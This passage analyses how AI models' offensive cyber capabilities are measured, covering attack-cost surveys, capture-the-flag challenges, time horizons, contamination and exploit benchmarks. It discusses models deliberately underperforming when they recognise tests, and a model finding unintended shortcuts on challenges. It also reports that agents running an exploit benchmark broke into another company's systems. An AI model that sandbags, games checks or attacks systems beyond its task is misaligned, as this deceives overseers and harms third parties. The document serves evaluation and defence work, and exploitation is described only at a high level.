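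The threshold is also relative to the total cost of the attack. A stage that makes up 5% of a $6 million operation costs $300,000, which is more than the average for weaponisation, but it would not count as a bottleneck. It would still be a bottleneck in practice for a group that could never raise $300,000.

### What the averages cover

The shares cannot be averages over only the attacks in which each stage was a bottleneck, although Rodriguez and colleagues present these figures that way. A stage needed a share of at least 10% to count as a bottleneck, so an average over bottleneck cases could not be below 10%, but four of the seven averages are. The seven shares also add up to 100.46%, which is about what we would expect if every average included every attack.

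The most likely explanation, inferred from the numbers, is that each share is an average over all thirteen attacks, including those where the stage was cheap. If so, weaponisation's share must have averaged more than 35.94% in the nine attacks where it was a bottleneck, because the other four pulled the overall average down. It is unclear whether the dollar figures are averages over the same attacks.

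The same inference shows how unusual SolarWinds was, an attack in which intruders hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network software. Excluding it lowers the average share of actions on objectives from 17.60% over thirteen attacks to 11.00% over twelve, so that stage must have made up about 97% of SolarWinds' cost. This share is extreme but possible, because the stage covers so much of an attack.

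Leaving SolarWinds out completely would also change the other rows. Weaponisation's average share would rise to about 39%, and the fair comparison is between that figure and 11% for actions on objectives. The dollar figures change even more. Actions on objectives has the highest average cost of any stage when SolarWinds is included, but without it the average falls below the listed figures for exploitation and for command and control. One attack should not affect an evaluator's priorities that much, so the shares without SolarWinds are the safer guide to a typical case. But they are a poor guide to the largest espionage operations, which might be what a government is worried about.

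### How far to trust the estimates

All ten experts worked for Google. That makes their estimates easier to compare, but they may all overlook the same things. People who test Google's own defences probably know more about writing exploits than about buying stolen passwords or renting servers under a false name. Experts from police forces, incident response firms and other companies might divide the costs differently.

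The assumed salary also affects the shares. Suppose a stage needs ten days of labour and $5,000 of servers. At a salary of $500,000 a year, the labour costs $20,000, or 80% of the total. For a criminal who earns $50,000 a year, the same labour costs $2,000 and the servers become the main expense. The survey may therefore overstate the importance of labour-intensive stages for poorly paid attackers, and those are the stages where AI seems most likely to help.

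With only one or two estimates per case, it is hard to know how much experts would disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives some indication, since it had nine experts assess the same attack scenario. Their estimates of how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage varied much more than their estimates of how it would change the probability of success. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but the other quantities have no upper limit. Neither do days of labour, so a third expert could have changed some of Google DeepMind's figures considerably. Averaging over thirteen attacks reduces this problem but does not justify reporting a share to two decimal places.

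The experts also estimated the cost of reproducing each attack from a description of the original. Stuxnet, for instance, used zero-day exploits, and an expert who already knows which flaws it used does not have to spend months searching for them. The estimates also need not include plans that the original attackers tried and abandoned. These missing costs would fall mostly on reconnaissance and weaponisation, which already have the largest shares. These two stages therefore probably do cost the most, and the survey may understate by how much.

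The survey also includes only famous attacks that largely worked. If endpoint protection stopped nine out of ten groups at installation, those nine would not appear among the cases, and the tenth might have found installation easy. The low share for installation therefore does not show that it is easy for attackers in general. The thirteen cases are also unlike most crime. Pellow's intruder used a known flaw and a stolen password, so weaponisation might have taken an afternoon.

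The cost of failure could also change the ranking of the stages. Suppose an attack costs $200,000, including $10,000 for the last stage. At 5% of the total, that stage is not a bottleneck under Google DeepMind's definition. But if defenders catch half of all attempts at that stage and the attacker then has to start over, each success costs $400,000 on average. An AI model that did the last stage for free would save the attacker $20,000 per success, while one that avoided detection would save $200,000.

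Real attackers can often reuse their tools after a failure, so the actual saving would usually be smaller. Even so, the example shows that a cheap stage can be a serious obstacle if it often fails, so evasion is worth testing even though the survey does not estimate its cost separately.

Estimating probabilities instead of effort would capture this risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack scenario using six quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, three probabilities of success, and the economic damage. The researchers asked participants to estimate only the first of the three probabilities, which suggests that estimating the full set would take a lot of work. Two stages with the same chance of success might also take very different amounts of time, such as a day and a year, so an evaluator would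 ideally ask experts for both the effort an attempt requires and its chance of success.

Another improvement would be to estimate the cost of the cheapest route to the goal as well as the route the original attacker took. Haga and colleagues' model does this by listing alternatives for each resource. Google DeepMind's experts estimated the cost of what the original attacker had done, even if a cheaper method has since appeared. If stolen passwords are now easy to buy, an attack that once depended on a custom exploit may no longer need one. Developing the exploit would then look like a bottleneck in the historical case but would not hold back a new attacker.

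These weaknesses matter because Google DeepMind uses such cost estimates to assess its models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes estimates for more than ten major attacks, made with one or two experts per case. The company also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, and used the results to interpret Gemini 3 Pro's test scores and to estimate how well its safeguards would work. An error in a stage's estimated cost could therefore affect how much weight the company gives to a high score on the skills that stage requires.

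A second survey would be a fairly cheap way to check these results. Google DeepMind could give the same thirteen descriptions, plus some of failed attacks, to experts from several other organisations, with at least five experts for each case. If weaponisation and reconnaissance still ranked highest, evaluators could be more confident in testing those skills first. If the new experts disagreed mainly about actions on objectives, that stage would be worth dividing into smaller parts before estimating its cost again.

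## Turning bottleneck skills into tests

A stage such as weaponisation involves too many kinds of work to test as a whole, so evaluators pick a skill that the stage depends on, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, and build a task that requires it. Pattern Labs developed 50 challenges of this kind with Google DeepMind, and Google has used them to test several generations of Gemini models.

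### Building the challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues report their results under four bottleneck skills:

- reconnaissance, which is gathering information about a target from public sources or from inside its network
- malware development
- vulnerability exploitation, which includes writing exploits that work despite the target's protections
- operational security, which is staying undetected and unidentified, and adapting to the target's defences

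Grouping tests by skill helps with skills an attacker may need at several stages, such as evasion, which the surveyed experts estimated adds cost across much of the kill chain. However, the team chose what to test from its first list of obstacles, which did not include costs. The number of challenges for each skill therefore does not reflect that skill's cost, and a total score out of 50 does not weight skills by cost.

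Next, the evaluators need a task that the model can complete only with the skill being tested. Suppose they copy Pellow's server to see whether a model can exploit its flaw, but leave an employee's password in a nearby file. The model might log in with the password instead. Rodriguez and colleagues confined each exploitation challenge to one service, machine, protocol or application, partly to rule out the use of stolen credentials. This makes the result easier to interpret but less realistic, since a real intruder would use the password.

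The evaluators then decide what to tell the model and which tools to provide. Small changes to this briefing can greatly affect the model's success rate. In one challenge, the model had to search a large file system for the flag without triggering a detector. In the original experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the detector worked and 5% when it could not.

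Rodriguez and colleagues used expert judgement to set each challenge's difficulty, and compared the challenges with public ones to keep the levels consistent.

| Level | What the challenge requires | Challenges | Solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in an unfamiliar place where it is not well hidden | 8 | 4 |
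| Medium | Completing several steps, such as exploiting more than one flaw together | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | Combining different kinds of insight with substantial programming | 12 | 1 |

The strawman challenges check that the test itself works. If a model fails them, the evaluators should look for a fault in the scaffold before drawing conclusions about the model's hacking skills.

### Attempts and scoring

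A language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each challenge many times. In the original experiment, the controller program counted a run as a success if the flag appeared in a command, its output or the model's own text within the 30-command limit. This check cannot establish whether the model used the intended skill.

The results can be reported as an average success rate or as the number of challenges that the model solved at least once. The second figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

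1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 33% chance of solving the challenge at least once in 20 attempts, 78% in 75 attempts and 98% in 200.

The better measure of success depends on the skill. An attacker developing an exploit can practise on a private copy of the software, fail 199 times and keep the version that works, so even one success in 200 matters. An intruder on a monitored network may be caught at the first mistake, so the average success rate is a better measure of operational security.

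In their framework, Rodriguez and colleagues also call for measuring how long a task takes, how much expertise the user needs and how easily the model can repeat the work on other targets. The published results cover only success rates. These are quicker to collect, but a model that solves a challenge in four minutes gets the same credit as one that takes four hours.

### What Gemini 2.0 Flash could do

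Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges at least once. The first version of the paper gave the total as 12, with six easy challenges solved and no hard ones, but its table of successes listed four easy challenges, four medium and one hard. With the two strawman challenges, that makes 11, which matches the later total.

The first version also reported 209 successes in 1,270 attempts, or 16%, which seems too high given the success rates in the same table. Even if the model had completed both strawman challenges every time, its average success rate would be below 10% with all 50 challenges weighted equally. Either the team made more attempts at the easier challenges or the table left out some successes.

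Rodriguez and colleagues gave the results by skill only as percentages. The counts in this table are a reconstruction:

| Skill | Reported share solved | Likely count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 | 20–64% |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 2–44% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 1–28% |

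If each challenge belongs to exactly one skill, only two sets of counts match all four percentages and add up to 50 challenges. One set gives 10 solved challenges and the other gives 11, so the second is almost certainly right. The table of successes also supports the second set, since it lists six evasion challenges.

The confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, assume that the challenges are a random sample of all those that could test each skill. The intervals are wide, and all four overlap. The largest gap, between operational security and vulnerability exploitation, would be just statistically significant (p = 0.04, Fisher's exact test) if that comparison had been planned in advance. But it is weak evidence of a real difference because it is the largest of six possible comparisons.

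It is weaker still because the challenges are not independent, so a model that can do one version of a task has a good chance of doing another. The team described 32 of the 50 as representative samples and the other 18 as variants of them. All six evasion successes came from two tasks, searching a file system and encrypting one, run with different detectors and briefings.

The skills also may not have been tested at equal difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 50% of the easy challenges but only 14% of the medium ones, so a skill with more easy challenges would look like a strength even if the model was no better at it. The mix of levels probably does not explain the whole result, because operational security accounted for three of the four medium successes and the only hard one. But the experts may have rated those challenges as harder than they were for a model. Rodriguez and colleagues note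 that operational security tasks rarely require a long series of commands with no syntax errors, and producing such a series was one of the model's main weaknesses.

The best-supported finding is that the model was not close to replacing a skilled attacker. It solved 4 of 28 medium challenges and 1 of 12 hard ones, with up to 30 attempts at each. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly judged that it could not carry out a whole attack or give significant help with a high-impact one. The ranking of the four skills is much less certain, and defenders should not base spending decisions on it.

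### Later Gemini models

In 2025 Google ran these challenges alongside 29 older ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). By November, when Google DeepMind reported on Gemini 3 Pro, it had retired the older tests because they added little information. It had also renamed some of the skill areas, which were now reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. These changes make it hard to compare the 2.0 Flash percentages with later results skill by skill, but the twelve hard challenges allow a rougher comparison.

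| Model | Attempts at each hard challenge | Hard challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10–30 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 50–200 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 11 of 12 |

Extra attempts could explain some of the rise from one to six, but not the rise from six to eleven, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro (100) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (200). However, Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt and had extra tools, including web search. Google DeepMind says these changes prevent a strict comparison, and that it cares more about measuring the newest model accurately than about keeping the test the same.

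That is a sensible priority for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it leaves the trend unclear. There are only twelve challenges, so running Gemini 2.5 Pro again with the new tools and step limit would be a small experiment, and it would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

Gemini 3 Pro also found an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven challenges it solved. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. Excluding them would lower the score from 11 of 12 to 9 of 12. Including them is the cautious choice when the aim is to detect danger, but it relies on the experts' view that the model could probably have solved both challenges the intended way.

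Google DeepMind and the same outside developer had also built 13 harder challenges, each requiring several attack stages in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. This result kept the model's overall assessment below Google's threshold for serious cyber risk, even though it had solved nearly all the single-skill challenges. Because the score counts only completed attacks, it doesn't show how far the model got in each challenge.

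Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Pro in cyber tests but was still below the threshold, according to its model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas. In an October 2026 summary quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, is approaching the threshold when run without safeguards.

The old hard set could not have contributed much to that change in assessment, because Gemini 3 Pro had already solved all but one of its challenges. Google probably relied on other evidence, such as results on harder tests.

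With eleven of the twelve solved, the old hard set can barely separate Google's newest models. Epoch AI gives the same problem as one reason people disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview. Its April version and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid the April version's large lead in developing exploits. Harder benchmarks later revealed the gap. Some people had also tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, which added to the confusion.

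### Grading difficulty

Expert judgement is the quickest way to grade a challenge's difficulty, but the grades describe difficulty for people. Outside the strawman challenges, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on a medium challenge, which it completed in 66% of attempts. It completed none of the easy challenges in the table of successes more than 50% of the time. On one hard evasion challenge, it succeeded 10% of the time, the same rate as on the medium version.

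The grades also mean little outside their own set. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Claude Opus 4 had a 65% success rate on a separate set of 48 challenges. The two sets' percentages don't show whether it was better than a Gemini model, because one set may have been easier.

AISI's grades, based on the years of experience a person would need, are easier to interpret. They are particularly useful to an evaluator who defines a bottleneck as the stage that needs the rarest skill. If a model can do work that normally takes ten years' experience, many more people may be able to attempt an attack. But experience is a rough measure, because someone with ten years in website security may be a beginner at breaking encryption, and a task that only a veteran can do might take five minutes.

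AISI has also measured difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that the model completes at a set reliability. A horizon of four hours at 80% reliability means the model succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

To estimate a time horizon, an evaluator can time experts on tasks of many lengths, or estimate the times, and then run the model on the same tasks. The evaluator fits a curve to the results, such as:

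*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A time horizon means little without its reliability level. When *b* is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability has only a two-hour horizon at 80%.

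Human time is a useful measure for bottleneck analysis because it is also one of the main costs of an attack. The survey's figure for weaponisation equals about 103 working days if it was all labour. A model with a horizon of two working days would need that horizon to double between five and six times to reach 103 days.

AISI first estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The model in the example would reach 103 days in nearly four years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster one. It could take over much of the work sooner, though, because attackers can divide 103 days of labour into shorter tasks.

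AISI's tasks then became too easy to measure the newest models' horizons, because those models were succeeding even on the longest ones. An evaluator can locate a model's horizon only if the model starts to fail as tasks get longer. If the longest task in a set takes a person 12 hours and a model completes every task, the model's horizon might be 20 hours or 200, and the estimate would depend largely on which curve the evaluator chose to fit.

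Longer tasks would fix this, but building them and timing experts on them is expensive. At the survey's salary figure of $2,000 a day, paying ten experts for ten working days each on a single task would cost $200,000. Evaluators can ask experts to estimate the time instead, which is cheaper but relies on the judgement that timing was meant to replace. Cyber ranges help somewhat because they give partial credit on long attacks.

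A single time horizon also averages over skills. A model might manage two-week tasks in exploit development but only one-hour tasks in evasion. Estimating a separate horizon for each bottleneck skill would be more useful for stage-based evaluation, but it requires enough tasks of every length for each skill. Google DeepMind's set, with 9 to 16 challenges per skill, would be too small.

### Contamination

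A test is contaminated if its challenges or their solutions were in the model's training text. The score is then too high, because the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Public CTFs are especially likely to be contaminated, since people often publish solutions to them.

Google DeepMind avoided public challenges for this reason. Pattern Labs' challenges were new and private, which greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. The challenge that Gemini 2.0 Flash completed in 66% of attempts involved a "1-day" (already public) flaw in a web server package. The model could have read about the flaw without having seen the challenge.

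Whether that spoils the result depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A model that remembers a published flaw can help a criminal attack any company that has not installed the patch, so the success should count in a test of exploiting known flaws. It is poor evidence that the model could find a new flaw.

Private challenges can also leak over time. A developer that uses one set for several generations of models has to keep transcripts of earlier tests out of its training data. Gemini 3 Pro also had a web search tool, which it might have used to find help. One way to check for leaks is to write a few new challenges of similar difficulty for each model. If the model does much worse on them than on the old ones, the old scores are probably too high.

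### Under-elicitation

Under-elicitation is the opposite problem, where the test gives the model too little help to show what it can do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash often used wrong or invented options for command-line tools. It also fell back on generic strategies and sometimes got stuck trying slight variations of the same one.

A better scaffold can catch a mistyped command and prompt the model to correct it, so an attacker could fix that weakness without waiting for a better model. A lack of new ideas is harder to fix from outside the model. Google DeepMind's scaffold for Gemini 3 Pro prompted the model to review its recent observations and check its strategy before each action. If the model's output contained an error, the scaffold sent the error back and allowed up to five tries.

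The test environment can also cause failures. If a practice server crashes, the model can get the same score as if it had not known what to do. Google DeepMind checked samples of transcripts for 12 kinds of problem, including invented information, errors in using tools and error messages from the environment. Refusals can also lower a score, as they did for the human participants in RAND's trial, so a capability test should include a version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off.

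An evaluator can never prove that a model would fail with every possible scaffold and budget, but can keep improving the set-up until the gains become small. If two weeks of work on the scaffold still raises the success rate by several percentage points, the evaluator should treat the current score as a lower bound and leave a margin above it when judging the risk.

### Deliberate underperformance

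A model might also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools would not fix this, because the model would have the ability but not use it.

A model should easily recognise a CTF, since real company servers do not usually contain a flag. Awareness of a test is therefore not good evidence of sandbagging by itself. Google DeepMind found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro showed it was aware of being in an artificial environment, but found no examples of sandbagging. DeepMind ran automated checks in every risk area and also inspected transcripts by hand for AI research and misalignment. It did not list cybersecurity as an area with manual inspection, although its cyber experts did examine the transcripts with shortcuts.

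Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 old hard challenges, so sandbagging could have hidden very little there. It could have hidden much more on the multi-stage challenges, none of which the model solved. Those challenges were also the main evidence that the model was below the threshold, so their transcripts most need careful reading.

To investigate, evaluators could split each multi-stage challenge into its stages and test each one separately. If the model reliably completes a stage in isolation but fails at it during the full attack, they can read the transcripts of the failed attacks to see whether the model lost track of earlier information, ran out of steps or gave up for no clear reason.

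The problem may be growing, since thezvi's review of Argon's safety documents describes evaluation awareness as much higher, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not in its cyber assessment. Outside testers can give a useful second opinion. They found, as Google did, that hard cyber tasks remained difficult for Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that can recognise Google's tests may also recognise theirs.

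## Tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

Vulnerability exploitation was Gemini 2.0 Flash's lowest-scoring skill in 2025, when it probably solved 1 of 16 challenges. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting flaws in browser software. Models improved a great deal in between, but the two tests also require different things. "Exploitation" can mean anything from making a program crash to taking over a fully protected phone, so a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the model had to achieve.

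### What exploitation involves

An attacker who wants to take control of a program through a flaw in its code may need up to six achievements.

| Achievement | What the attacker has at the end |
|---|---|
| Locating a flaw | Knowledge of which lines of code are at fault |
| Triggering it | An input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing |
| Building an exploit for a known flaw | An input that makes the program run the attacker's own code |
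| Making the exploit reliable against protections | An exploit that works nearly every time on the normal, protected version |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | An exploit for which no patch exists |
| Combining several flaws | A route through several layers of defence |

A crash shows that a program has mishandled its memory, but turning that mistake into an exploit takes much more work. The attacker usually has to build primitives, which are limited abilities such as reading or changing a chosen part of the program's memory, and combine them until the program runs the attacker's code.

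Protections make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. One common protection puts code and data at random positions in memory each time the program starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where they are. Another is a sandbox, which confines a program, or part of one, so that an attacker who takes it over still can't reach the rest of the computer.

Few attacks need all six achievements. The maker of Pellow's server had already published a patch, so the intruder needed only a working exploit for a known flaw. Spies who want to break into fully patched software need one or more unknown flaws. Reliability matters most to an attacker who may get only one chance. In the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note that reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

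### Puzzles, published flaws and crashes

Cybench, an early standard test from 2024, has 40 CTF tasks from four hacking competitions, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to about 25 hours.

Each task requires a model to find a flaw, exploit it and produce the flag, so it combines several of the achievements in the table. However, competition organisers plant the flaws, usually in fairly small programs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find a flaw in real software with a million lines of code.

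*CVE-Bench* (2025) uses real flaws instead. It measures whether a model can exploit 40 published vulnerabilities in web applications, including website management systems and AI tools. All 40 have a severity of at least 9.0 out of 10 on a standard industry scale. Flaws that are easier to exploit score higher on this scale, so the test may contain more easy ones than a random selection would.

At first, the best agents could exploit up to 13% of the flaws in CVE-Bench. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both CVE-Bench and its own CTF set because its models were scoring close to the maximum, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

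*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, the model receives a program's source code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. This task therefore measures how well a model can locate and trigger a flaw given a substantial hint, and a model can get full marks without building an exploit.

The best agents scored about 20% on CyberGym when it launched in June 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. As depthfirst notes, most published scores still come from Level 1, where the agent gets a description of the flaw. Level 0, the hardest setting, provides no description. A 90% score at Level 1 therefore does not mean that a model can find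 90% of the flaws in a program without being told what to look for. Models can find some, though, and work on the benchmark led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI uses a similar but harder test, SEC-bench Pro, which covers 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines, the components that run the code in web pages. Astra scored 85.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 79.1%. OpenAI had to improve the grading first, because the public version did not reliably distinguish inputs that triggered the intended flaw from those that triggered a different one.

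Other benchmarks also test defensive work. *BountyBench* (2025) scores detecting, exploiting and patching as three separate tasks, using flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends CyberGym to cover the whole process from discovering a flaw to writing a patch. Separate scores are useful because a model that is good at detecting and patching but poor at exploiting would help defenders more than attackers.

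### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) criticizes tests that count a crash as a successful exploit, because the hardest work comes after the crash. Its benchmark uses 41 published flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and many other programs. The model receives the source code, a short description and the patch. Because it can locate the flaw mostly by reading the patch, the benchmark mainly measures how well it can trigger flaws and build exploits that work despite V8's protections.

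The grading program checks for 16 capabilities, grouped here into five steps. The results are from May 2026, when each model had three attempts at each flaw and up to 300 turns per attempt.

| Step | Capabilities | Score for stopping here | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the faulty code | 2 | 13% | 41 flaws | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | 31% | 37 | 27 | 24 |
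| Controlling memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 56% | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Reaching memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 88% | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Taking control and running the attacker's code | 2 | 100% | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Each flaw count is the number of flaws on which a model demonstrated at least one capability at that step, except in the last row, which counts only flaws where the model ran its own code. Each score is what a model would get if it demonstrated every capability up to that step.

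Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws (59%) but fully exploited none, so it would have looked fairly capable on a test that counted crashes and scored zero on one that counted only complete exploits. The intermediate steps show that it usually failed at or before V8's sandbox. More turns probably would not have helped much, because Lee and Brumley found that failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit.

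ExploitBench's grading program runs each exploit three times, rearranging the memory each time, and credits a capability only if it works in all three runs. This tests whether an exploit works reliably, but not how consistently the model can produce one. Mythos Preview typically produced a complete exploit in two of its three attempts at each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited, and two successes counted the same as three.

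*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that captures a flag. Evaluators can switch individual protections on or off to see how much each one hinders exploitation. In May 2026, with the protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Turning protections on lowered success rates substantially, but not to zero.

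The two benchmarks also differ in how they treat a model that exploits the wrong flaw. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to check that the model used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 did not count because it had used a different flaw. ExploitBench has no such judge because Lee and Brumley wanted to avoid the errors and biases of AI grading. A model that runs its own code by another route can therefore still get full marks.

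Evaluators who want to know whether a model can build an exploit from a given flaw should use ExploitGym's rule, even though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. They should also have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI has since used a version of the benchmark that stays offline throughout each attempt.

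### What Astra's 100% means

OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI ran both models without their production safeguards. According to the system card, each model had five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ended with the model running its own code, the flaw counted as 100%. Otherwise, its score was the share of the 16 capabilities that the model demonstrated across all five attempts.

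Astra's perfect score therefore means that it ran its own code at least once for all 41 flaws. Sol's 78.5% does not show that it fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws, because a model could score 88% by reaching memory outside the sandbox for every flaw without ever taking control of the program.

Astra could have scored 100% even if some of its attempts failed. If a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at each flaw, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of exploiting any one flaw at least once in five attempts and about a 66% chance of doing so for all 41. Astra is probably more reliable than that, since it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

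Contamination is a bigger concern because the flaws are public. In one example from OpenAI, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to run its own code. That attempt earns full marks under ExploitBench's rules.

Mythos Preview did exceptionally well on the flaw that Astra failed to exploit in that attempt. Publicly known exploits for the flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex, Cheng and colleagues report. Astra's 100% therefore doesn't show that it was better than Mythos Preview at every task in the benchmark.

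To reduce the risk of memorised answers, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0%. Sol scored 5.5%, but a footnote in the announcement says the 300-turn limit lowered its score, which rose to 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. So Astra's lead is probably closer to threefold than sevenfold.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% should not be attributed to memorisation alone, because OpenAI also changed the task. Models had to run their own code in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8, and some of the 20 flaws may not allow this. The scoring also appears to be different. The share of 20 flaws solved would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% is probably an average success rate. All three scores are consistent with ten attempts per flaw, with 78, 11 and 23 successes out of 200.

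If 39.0% is an average, it is possible to work out roughly what Astra would have scored under a best-of-five rule. At one extreme, it always succeeds on some flaws and never on the others, and its score stays at about 39%. At the other, it has a 39% chance on every flaw, and the score becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 92%

The comparable figure could therefore be from 39% to 92%, assuming independent attempts and ignoring partial credit. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the number of successes for each flaw.

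Even the lower figure is evidence of skill, because Astra could not have memorised exploits for flaws that nobody had disclosed when its training data ended. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Pellow's intruder used a flaw whose patch was two months old, and Astra's result suggests that a model can build exploits for some flaws that recent. But V8 is very different from Pellow's server, so the 39.0% is not an estimate of the chance that Astra could have broken in.

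### FrontierCyber

Exploit tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a flaw to start from. Cheng and colleagues instead had models both find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. But the total depends heavily on how much money each contract held, so one poorly written contract with a large balance can add more to it than several difficult ones.

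Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a broader approach that uses real phones, routers, databases, browsers and other products. For each challenge, Irregular specifies the product and its settings, the goal, and the model's starting access and tools. It does not plant flaws or tell the model where to look. The model might control an ordinary app on a phone, for example, and have to copy a file that the app has no permission to read. The model can take any route it finds, and a hidden flag confirms success.

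This design makes the test more like a real attack, but nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is, or even whether it is possible. Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the product's complexity, its protections and how closely other researchers have examined it. After the run, experts compare the prediction with what the models did.

Evaluators also look for partial progress. Irregular might install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model access only through the browser, which should not be able to detect other installed apps. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

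Real products also change, and a flaw that was unknown in June might be public by September, making the same challenge easier. To keep comparisons fair, Irregular compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Evaluators who want to track progress therefore have to run the old model again instead of comparing scores from different months.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra and Sol on 226 challenges.

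| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty levels did not predict the models' success well. Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with each level from Easy to Hard. Irregular warns that its prediction for any single challenge may be wrong, but these results are averages over whole groups. As with Google DeepMind's challenges, the levels may reflect difficulty for people more than for models. Until Irregular recalibrates them, the overall success rate is more informative than Astra's 39% on Hard challenges.

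Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges seems meaningful. If it could solve them as often as the Hard ones, it would have only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. But with so few challenges, a model that could solve 20% of such challenges would still fail them all about a fifth of the time.

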